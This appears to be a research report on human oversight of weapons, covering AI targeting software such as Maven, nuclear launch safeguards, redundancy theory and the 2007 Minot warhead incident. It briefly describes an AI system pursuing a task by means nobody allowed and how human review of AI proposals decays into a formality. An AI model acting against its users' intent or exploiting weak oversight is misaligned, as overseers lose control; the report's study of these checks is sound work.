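# Human oversight of weapons and other dangerous technologies: what it has prevented and where it fails

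## What human oversight is and what it is meant to prevent

Human oversight of a weapon or other dangerous technology means that a person can examine a dangerous action and stop it, change it or refuse to carry it out. Armed forces rely on it for nuclear missiles, air defences and, more recently, software that proposes targets.

The American military's main AI targeting platform, Maven Smart System, lets an officer select a target and order a strike in one program, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target, such as a truck, on a live drone feed. When the officer selects the target, the program ranks the aircraft that could attack it, showing how long each would need, how far it would have to fly and how much fuel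 it would use. The officer then picks an aircraft and orders the strike. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran.

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that recommends actions, such as striking a target, for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With Maven, the officer can look at the truck again and reject the recommendation, but might not notice that the truck belongs to a farmer, or might notice and not speak up.

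*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means noticing that something is going wrong, and intervening, which means acting to stop it. The division applies to older technology too. For example, a guard with no way to stop a technician from tampering with a warhead can monitor but not intervene. The paper's definition also requires that an organisation assign people to the role and train them for it. That is too narrow for weapons, because it leaves out a soldier who refuses an unlawful order but whose job description never mentioned oversight.

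### Three forms of oversight

A chain of command passes orders down from whoever holds authority to whoever fires, and each person in it can question an order or refuse it, though refusing has consequences. Commanders also exercise oversight in advance. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* gives the examples of confining an autonomous weapon to a fixed area, certain kinds of military target or a limited period.

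Another form of oversight requires a second person's agreement before a dangerous step can go ahead. Under a two-person rule, two qualified people must act together. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires each person to have technical knowledge of the task and be in a position to detect an incorrect or unauthorised operation. A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, so nobody can arm the weapon without a code held by someone elsewhere. US Air Force nuclear doctrine groups these locks with the two-person concept and personnel screening as measures against accidental or unauthorised use.

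Oversight can also come from an operator who watches a machine and interrupts it if it goes wrong, as the crew of an automated air-defence battery does. Just Security's analysis suggests that operators may in some ways have the least control of anyone involved, because designers have already decided what the system can recognise and what the screen displays, and commanders have decided where to send it. Public debate still tends to treat the operator as the ultimate safeguard.

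Real arrangements mix these forms. The officer looking at the truck is both part of a chain of command and the operator of a machine. In this scene, the officer doesn't need a second person to agree.

### Four dangers, and who would have to stop each

*Unauthorised use* is use by someone who has access to the technology but no right to use it that way, such as a launch officer who decides alone to fire. Either a colleague on the spot or whoever holds the code has to stop it. Much of the American nuclear system is designed to prevent this. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes how officials vet everyone with unescorted access through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of the personnel file and an interview, then re-evaluate them periodically.

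*Authorised misuse* is unlawful or reckless use ordered by someone with the proper authority. Codes and locks don't prevent it, because the codes are genuine. Only the people who receive the order can stop it, by refusing, unless the law gives someone else a veto. The Department of Defense requires that a US nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. A reckless presidential order that crews carried out promptly would meet this standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), an American advocacy group, proposed that two other high-level officials should each have to approve the president's order. If two such officials couldn't be reached quickly after a nuclear attack, the president could decide with one of them, or alone. The veto would therefore bind a president who wanted to strike first, but might lapse in the confusion after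 an attack, when a second opinion could be very valuable.

*Honest error* occurs when people act in good faith on false information, such as a sensor's report of missiles that do not exist or a wrong address passed on by an analyst. To catch the mistake, someone like the officer in the opening scene needs another source of information or has to take the time to look again. For errors that end in a fire or a crash, American weapon designers decided not to depend on a person. Physical barriers and components that fail safely in heat must keep the chance of a nuclear detonation to no more than one in a million per credible accident before the weapon has received its enabling signals, with or without human intervention. The designers still relied on a person to establish intent, by requiring someone to enter an unlocking signal that cannot be stored inside the weapon.

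The remaining danger is *a machine that acts against its users' intent*, either because of a fault or because an AI system pursues its task by means that nobody allowed. The operator has to stop it. If the operator cannot reach it, the last people who could have stopped it are those who designed it or chose to deploy it. In practice, this danger overlaps with honest error. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed human error, failures in the interaction between operator and machine, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy hacking among the possible causes of unintended attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. As a rough test, the error was human if the machine followed a mistaken instruction, and a better-informed colleague might have caught it. If the instruction was right and the machine did something else, a colleague with the same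 controls may be no help.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military machines mostly use different terms, which place the human in relation to "the loop", the process by which a system decides and acts. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the term in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action. For weapons, this means that a person must choose the target, but nobody needs to be able to call the weapon back. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the propeller noise. A human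 was in the loop because the crew had chosen the ship.

A human on the loop can only watch the system and interrupt it. Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, can select and fire at incoming missiles by itself under rules that people set beforehand, because an attack may leave no time to approve each shot. Operators monitor it and can halt it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators may be too late to prevent the first wrong engagement, though they can prevent later ones.

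A person who is out of the loop has no part in what a system does once it has started. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one, and the people who launch it do not know in advance which radar it will hit. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares Harpy with HARM, a homing missile also used against radars. HARM has a range of about 55 miles and detonates about four and a half minutes after launch. Harpy can travel more than 300 miles and search for two and a half hours, and during that time the launch crew's knowledge of what is below it becomes outdated.

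Sources disagree about whether a weapon with a human on the loop, meaning one that a person supervises and can override, is autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as those with a human out of the loop and puts supervised weapons in a separate class. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a Patriot firing by itself is autonomous even with a human on the loop. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report counted some supervised weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. States have not agreed on an international definition, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90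 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts.

DiNapoli would drop the "loop" terms altogether. He argues that the human's position depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, and on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. His other complaint, which seems more serious, is that the terms set no minimum standard for the human's involvement. An officer who approves every strike without looking is still in the loop. Many diplomats and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", meaning control over force that is real and not only formal. People disagree about what would make it real. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, notes that for some people the phrase means a hand on the trigger, while for others an engineer who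 coded part of the targeting years earlier may have exercised some of the control.

### Five conditions for a human check

What the person at the controls has to work with is a better guide to oversight than their place in the loop. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues turn this into working requirements, including available time, authority and willingness. Neither group lists independence separately, but a second person needs it to add anything to the first. Including it gives five requirements for a human check: information, time, authority to stop the action, independence from whoever proposed it, and willingness to use that authority.

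A fictional case shows how they can differ. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian-harm monitor Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, an analyst has three minutes to confirm that a man called Christo is an enemy fighter. Software has given Christo a risk score of seven out of ten, which is the threshold. Both organisations criticise military AI, and a story cannot show how often such things happen, but each step is easy to follow.

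Overseers need *information*. The analyst sees plenty of evidence but can check little of it. The suspicious text message is in a dialect the analyst doesn't speak, and with the duty translator unavailable, the analyst has to rely on a machine translation. Overseers also have to pay attention, because even a good display doesn't inform someone who has stopped looking at it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that the mind wanders.

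An analyst who is running out of time may confirm a target without reading the rest of its file. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS's analysts disagree, arguing that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour. They cite army exercises in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The exercises are strong evidence about output, but they don't show whether the 20 examined each target as carefully as the 2,000 had.

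Christo's analyst can reject the score, so the condition of authority is met, at least on paper. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that the workplace ignores. Gaube and colleagues warn of the resulting illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

Human oversight also depends on the checker's independence. The translation, the risk score and the classified social media posts all reach the analyst through the software that flagged Christo, so an analyst who reviews them is rereading the software's output more than checking it. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Two officers who consult the same faulty radar are as exposed to this as two identical valves. A checker can also lose independence if the person who proposed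 the strike is a superior who writes the checker's performance evaluation.

Human control requires an operator who is willing to intervene. It cannot consist of "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch", as Holland Michel puts it. An operator may leave the switch alone because the organisation rewards quick acceptance, or because of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Experiments have measured the extent of this over-reliance. The opposite is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. An air-defence operator who overrides a correct warning can lose the ship. Willingness to overrule a machine is therefore useful only if the operator has some ability to tell when to do so.

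This report uses these five conditions to assess the evidence in later sections. Which conditions matter most probably depends on the danger. Someone who receives a reckless order may understand it and lack only the independence or nerve to refuse. Honest errors tend to get through because people who would have stopped them don't know about them.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

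Failures of oversight cause damage and lead to inquiries, but when a check works, often nothing happens and nobody records it. The record is therefore skewed toward failures, and this bias affects each kind of evidence differently.

Accident reports and investigations of insiders examine causes in depth, but they start from cases that went wrong and so cannot give a rate of failure. Archives on nuclear crises contain many near misses, events that could have led to disaster but did not. Historians can often establish what a duty officer did, but they can only guess what would have happened if the officer had acted differently. The claim that one person prevented a war sometimes rests entirely on that guess. Histories of refused orders prove that refusal is possible, but they leave out unrecorded refusals and most quiet obedience, so they cannot show how often people refuse.

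Unlike any of these, experiments can give similar people the same task with and without a machine's advice and compare the results. However, the volunteers are seldom tired or frightened, and nobody dies if they are wrong. Reports from current wars describe decisions with real stakes, but much is kept secret, and many of the people who talk have a reason to praise or condemn the system. Tests of AI systems show what a system did in a particular set-up, which may resemble its later use closely or hardly at all. Theory can establish what follows if a check meets certain assumptions, but not whether a given missile crew meets them. Legal texts are good evidence of what a government has required, but they reveal little about what an operator does with three minutes left.

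## Theory: when a human check should work

### The always/never dilemma

A missile crew can go wrong by launching without a proper order or by failing to launch when it has one. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when ordered and never otherwise, but measures that help with one requirement can weaken the other. The president must be able to use the American arsenal even after a devastating attack, because an adversary who thought a surprise attack could disable it would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. However, one accidental or unauthorised detonation could start an escalation that threatens civilisation.

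Giving more officers a veto makes an illegitimate launch less likely, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer goes along with an illegitimate launch 1 time in 100 and refuses a genuine order 1 time in 100. If two officers must both turn a key and their errors are independent, an illegitimate launch gets through 1 time in 10,000. But a genuine order fails if either refuses, which happens about 1 time in 50. With ten officers who each hold a veto, nearly one genuine order in ten would fail.

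Commanders can regain reliability by letting any one of several crews launch, but each additional crew adds another chance of a wrongful launch. Feaver makes the same point about giving lower ranks launch authority in advance. Delegating this authority may frustrate an enemy's plans for a first strike, but someone might then fire without authorization or in the confusion of battle. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that delegating early in a crisis makes escalation to nuclear use more likely.

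Some measures serve one side of the dilemma with little or no harm to the other. American warheads contain sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has experienced the spin and altitude change of a real delivery. These sensors guard against accidents and, if they work, hardly hinder intended use. The reforms Feaver likes best would give the president more time to decide, for example through better missile defences or communications that reach every relevant adviser. Extra time serves "never" without weakening "always", as long as the arsenal survives the delay.

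If a leader followed the correct procedure but ordered a launch because of a false warning, the launch would still meet both requirements, and only someone who doubted the warning could prevent it. Elise Rowan calls this a "miscalculated launch" in a chapter of the CSIS collection *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015).

### The arithmetic of a second officer

The figure of 1 in 10,000 holds only if the two officers fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each officer's failures are common-cause failures, such as both trusting the same misleading display. The chance that both fail is then

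0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 925. The shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it. A third officer who is exposed to the same shared causes improves the figure only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas three independent officers would fail together once in a million. Halving the shared causes does more good than the third officer, since it brings the original pair to about 1 in 1,700.

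Nobody knows the true shared fraction for a missile crew. Rowan notes that failures in nuclear systems can be linked in subtle ways, or in ways that appear only under severe stress, and that multiplying their separate probabilities may then understate the risk. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to estimating human error at civilian reactors, includes a dependence adjustment specifically for a second checker.

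The shared fraction probably also varies with the danger. An officer who decides alone to fire has some private motive that a colleague is unlikely to have on the same day. When a president gives a reckless order, both officers have had the same training and receive the same authentic codes, so if one obeys, the other probably will too. If nine-tenths of their failures to refuse had shared causes, the pair would fail about 1 time in 111, hardly better than the 1 in 100 for one officer alone. Even that 1 in 100 is surely too low for people who have trained for years to carry out this kind of order.

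### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Since the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, sociologists and political scientists have debated whether organisations can make dangerous technology safe by adding checks. Perrow (1999) argued in *Normal Accidents* that major accidents become almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Nobody can foresee all the ways the parts of a complex system will interact, and tight coupling means that a fault spreads before anyone has time to understand it.

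High-reliability theorists answered that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and credited features such as continuous training, attention to small failures and redundancy. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises their claim that redundancy, in the form of several independent channels of communication and decision, can make the whole reliable. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft.

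Scott Sagan, a political scientist who had documented many near misses with American nuclear weapons, thought this too optimistic. In his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned that the extra guards posted at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make those sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for attackers. Each guard may also relax because others are watching, which Sagan called social shirking, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. Redundancy can also hide errors, because a system with a working backup keeps running after a part fails, so nobody notices the failure.

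NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. That is plausible, but a hundred diligent reviewers could also have missed the error if they all relied on the same drawings.

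Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's pessimistic result depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every added guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the chance of stopping it peaks at 84% with two guards and drops to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that every added guard multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85. Protection then climbs to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. Bunn's version seems more realistic, since guard forces of more than six people are common and presumably not worthless. But neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how much guards shirk, as Bunn acknowledges. He also points out that a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, so adding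 staff can help against insiders.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation. Infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence alone did not make larger guard forces less secure. The result depends a good deal on the assumption that managers' capacity to supervise stays fixed as they hire more guards, so it is better evidence against hiring guards faster than managers can vet them than against hiring more guards at all.

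*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both camps overgeneralise. Perrow placed nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet in more than 60 years none had detonated by accident. The high-reliability researchers picked organisations with good records, so they could not show that the habits they observed produced those records. They also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Leveson and colleagues say that redundancy protects against random individual failures in systems with some slack, but not against design flaws. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger relied partly on a backup seal, but the failure of the main seal caused the backup to fail too.

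On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing, and high-reliability theorists cite this as proof that authority should sit with people close to the danger. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can only stop the landing, which is almost always safe because the aircraft can circle and there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Vetoing a planned strike on a parked truck seems more like stopping a carrier landing, since the officer can usually wait and look again. An air-defence operator with a missile approaching has no safe state to fall back on, so a veto that anyone can easily use makes sense for the strike but may get people killed in the air-defence battery.

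Sagan judged the Cold War less bleakly than his theory might suggest. In a passage from his book *The Limits of Safety*, reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the military had performed worse than people knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, sensors detect 99% of attacks, and a false alarm occurs on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there will be one real attack, which the sensors will almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how well the evidence indicates it, gives the chance that a particular alarm is real:

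(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

An officer who disbelieves every alarm will therefore be right about 99 times in 100. In a 30-year career, this officer would dismiss about 11 false alarms and have roughly a nine in ten chance of retiring before any real attack came. Colleagues would see excellent judgement, although the officer had never weighed the evidence for any alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a missile warning in 1983, did what both a shrewd officer and a habitual sceptic would have done, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone which he was.

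A second sensor would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. If another system with the same error rates also raised an alarm that day, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1% to about 91%. But if one false alarm in ten came from a fault that triggered both systems, the chance after both alarms would be only about 9%. Rowan recalls that in 1979 a training tape was mistaken for a massive Soviet attack, and a second screen fed by the same tape would have added no evidence.

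The chance of an attack on a given day is the hardest number to estimate, because there is no record of past nuclear missile attacks to calculate it from, and it surely changes with events. If an officer believed during a crisis that the chance that day was 1 in 100, the same single alarm would be 91% likely to be real. The officer's view of the news would then affect the decision more than the equipment would.

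### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two abilities that people tend to lump together as "good judgement". *Sensitivity* is how well a person can distinguish bad actions from sound ones. The *threshold* is how much evidence of a problem the person needs before stopping an action. Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the share of bad actions stopped and the share of sound actions stopped by mistake:

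d′ = z(bad actions stopped) − z(sound actions stopped),

where z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the person is guessing. Here are four invented officers who review proposed strikes:

| Officer | Bad strikes stopped | Sound strikes stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Urged to be cautious | 98% | 50% | 2 |
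| Urged to be quick | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Ordinary instructions, better information | 93% | 7% | 3 |

Urging caution raises an officer's threshold for approving a strike but doesn't improve the officer's ability to tell sound strikes from bad ones. The cautious officer stops nearly every bad strike but also half of the sound ones, which is the always/never dilemma for a single person. The officer with better information avoids this dilemma and makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

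The best threshold depends on how common bad proposals are and on what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in words is

(sound proposals ÷ bad proposals) × (stake in a sound proposal ÷ stake in a bad one).

A "stake" is the benefit of deciding correctly plus the harm from deciding wrongly. The answer is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the strike is bad than if it is sound before the officer should stop it. If 1 proposal in 20 is bad, the ordinary officer's threshold is right when the stake in a bad strike is 19 times the stake in a sound one. The cautious threshold is right when the stake is about 140 times as large, and the quick one when it is about 2.6 times as large. Commanders who press for speed are therefore making an implicit moral judgement about how to weigh civilian deaths against lost targets.

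The same paper describes over-reliance on a machine as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. That covers only part of the problem, because an officer who approves strikes without opening the file has no sensitivity, so moving the threshold won't help.

More information doesn't necessarily raise sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models that check other systems' recommendations, predicts that a checker will reject more recommendations when it gets a more detailed account of how they were produced. The added detail contains more claims to verify, and the checker may treat any it can't confirm as a sign of error. People may behave differently, but the prediction is a reason to measure both sensitivity and the tendency to reject before calling a fuller display an improvement.

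*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that when a machine has already classified a target, an officer's best response to their own evidence depends on what the machine reported. The officer should therefore use two thresholds, one for each classification the machine can report. If the machine is usually right, overruling it takes strong evidence, so an officer who follows this rule will seldom change the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) estimated how much a person contributes to outcomes when working with an automated weapon. They found that the contribution was often small, even when the person had major functions to perform. Their model ignores time and assumes that everyone's error rates are known and stable. Even so, it suggests that an officer can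 do the job perfectly and still have little influence on who gets hit.

### Minutes per decision

All of this takes time, and the time available is easy to calculate:

time per decision = reviewers × hours ÷ decisions.

Four reviewers who each work ten hours a day can spend 30 minutes on each proposal if they receive 80 a day. If new software produces 800 a day, they have three minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the team can check only 120 a day, and either the other 680 go through unexamined or all 800 are reviewed too quickly.

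Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states this as a limit: review is substantive only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the reviewers' total time. Beyond that, review becomes nominal. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito is writing about institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much people submit, and calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. A military headquarters has more control over its workload, because it can set its software to propose fewer targets if its commanders are willing.

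Patent offices also provide some evidence. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual American examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. The examiners then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Examiners spend 19 hours on an average application, so this can happen even when reviewers have far more than three minutes.

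The errors went in that direction because the patent office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse it has to grant it. The effect of time pressure on a targeting cell also depends on the default. It leads to more strikes if a strike goes ahead unless the analyst objects, and to fewer if the analyst must first confirm the target. Changing the default requires no extra staff, though a commander may not like the delay.

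A veto has become a formality when the reviewer's decision no longer depends on whether the proposal is good. This can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a test: an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes "is not reviewing". If 5% of the 800 daily proposals were bad, a team that caught even one bad proposal in ten would reject about four a day, so a week without a rejection would be strong evidence that the team was not really reviewing them.

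A reviewer could reject 5% of proposals at random and look conscientious, so the number of rejections is not enough to show that the check works. A better test, from the same paper, is to plant known faults among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. That count and the share of sound proposals rejected together give the reviewer's sensitivity.

### Fear, loyalty and blame

These calculations assume that failures happen by chance, as when a valve sticks, but people act for reasons. An insider who wants to misuse a weapon can wait for a shift with the laziest partner, and a partner who is also a friend may believe the insider's excuse.

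Fear can reduce the protection that extra people provide. Bunn reports that guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and that they expected their colleagues to run too. Ten guards who think this way may protect a plant no better than one. In a crisis, officers may not weigh probabilities at all. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* that people under such pressure fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling, shaped by their beliefs and culture.

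Loyalty can help a check work or undermine it. Feaver asks whether the people who push the buttons would carry out a nuclear order, given what they know about nuclear war. He also asks whether the chain of command would recognise an authentic order as a legal one, since the military trains its members to refuse illegal orders. He is also concerned about a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates a stronger incentive to find ways round them so that they can do their jobs. Norman has seen the same problem in civilian workplaces, where the most dedicated workers prop open locked doors with waste baskets, which an engineer's calculation of the lock's reliability would not take into account.

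Blame is one of the stakes in the threshold formula, because an officer's decisions depend partly on personal consequences. If superiors reprimand an analyst for every target that escapes and never for a mistaken approval, the analyst has good reason to approve, whatever the harm to people on the ground. Douer and Meyer use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who bear moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, although they could do little to prevent the failure. An officer who expects to end up in that position might check more carefully, or might always follow the machine in order to say afterwards that anyone would have done the same.

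## Investigations of unauthorised use: locks, paired officers and insiders

To fire a nuclear weapon without permission, an insider would have to reach it, arm it and launch it before a colleague could intervene. American safeguards obstruct each step. Armed forces, laboratories, airlines and intelligence agencies have tried similar safeguards, and investigators have examined several cases in which an insider got past them.

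### How the United States guards nuclear weapons against their custodians

The simplest obstacle is the two-person rule, which keeps anyone from being alone with a weapon, when they could tamper with it unseen. A Department of Defense directive bars people with "Sigma 14" access, who know how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards, from any two-person team that could get to a weapon.

A partner is a weak safeguard if they are drunk, indebted or mentally unwell, so the military also screens everyone in these jobs. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) makes one official, usually a commander, responsible for certifying each person and observing them frequently. Members must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Members the official cannot routinely observe must agree to reviews of their medical, police and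 credit records. The official can suspend someone at once, for example during a course of medication, without starting permanent removal. All members take drug tests, and some who work in nuclear command and control also face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025).

Screening depends heavily on honesty. A commander can watch someone at work but learns about a breakdown at home mostly from that person, a friend or a doctor. People who report their own problems risk losing their jobs, so those with the most to report have a reason to keep quiet.

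Permissive action links, the coded locks on the weapons themselves, came from a worry that allies might use them without permission. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recounts an inspection of American nuclear weapons in Germany and Turkey around 1960. Inspectors found aircraft on the runway with fully operational nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. American control consisted of an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb.

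In an early design that Agnew described in 1961, a small decoder deep inside the weapon interrupted its arming circuits. When someone sent the right code through a cable from a socket on the outside, the decoder completed the circuits and the weapon could be armed. Later locks took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. With six digits and, say, ten attempts, a thief who guessed would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the code. Designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock, so they built later weapons to become permanently inoperable if anyone tried.

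The military resisted the locks for years. It came to accept them partly because commanders could disperse locked weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without giving up control over their use. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the American defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. It took two more years to fit them.

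According to War on the Rocks, an authentication code proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while an enabling code physically unlocks a missile or warhead. Unlocking the weapon doesn't establish who sent the order, so a crew that holds the enabling code can launch whether or not it has the authority.

The military also splits the ability to launch between crews. Two officers staff each launch centre for the Minuteman missiles, which sit in underground silos in the United States. Their controls are too far apart for one person to work alone. Normally a second crew in another centre must also turn its keys, and other crews can cancel a command that only one centre has sent. These safeguards protect against two officers who conspire, or one who forces the other at gunpoint.

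Submarines long relied on people alone to prevent an unauthorised launch. Communications with a submerged boat are unreliable, so a lock that needed a code from ashore might have stopped the crew from carrying out a genuine order. Bellovin describes a launch procedure that involved several keys, the public address system and most of the crew. The navy later added a coded control to its submarines as well.

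### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said that for years the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military denied this to Congress that year, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

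Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 edition shows a panel with eight dials and instructs crews to leave them at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Given that wording, crews may have dialled in something else in wartime, but Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code, only one for turning a switch. The 1978 edition has such a step because Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had installed new panels in 1977 that needed a code from higher authority.

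The command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes the change as removing the enabling code from the launch centre. This seems to settle the main point, that crews previously had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The Air Force may have meant "code" in a narrow sense, but its denial doesn't address the crews' access. Bellovin's history repeats the story of the zeros, but it cites Blair elsewhere, so it may not be independent confirmation.

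The change was made to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer missile officers, and those who remained would have to serve more often, so it planned to let one of the two sleep during a shift. That would have left one person awake with the means to unlock the missiles, and the new lock made up for this. According to Blair, crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. If so, on some nights before 1977 the main obstacles to a launch by a lone officer were a sleeping colleague and the crews in other centres.

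The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes that enable and launch Minuteman missiles, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Procedural Violation* reported that a missile crew fell asleep while they were supposed to be watching a container of launch codes. Nobody could have used the codes, because they had already been replaced, the container stayed locked, and guards controlled access to the building.

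### From Minot to Barksdale, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under its left wing that nobody on board knew about. The flight was part of a programme to move old cruise missiles with their warheads removed, and the plane was supposed to carry twelve of them, six on each of two racks called pylons.

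Nobody intended misuse, so the flight was an honest error in this report's terms. It is still among the best evidence on the two-person rule and related checks, because investigators asked more than 70 witnesses how people had actually carried out those checks.

Planners at Minot replaced one of the pylons on the list with another whose parts would expire sooner. Technicians removed the warheads from the replacement pylon, but the supervisors' daily slides still listed the old one. Major General Douglas Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, found that everyone in the squadron ignored the official printed schedule and used the slides instead. So on 29 August a team went to collect the old pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

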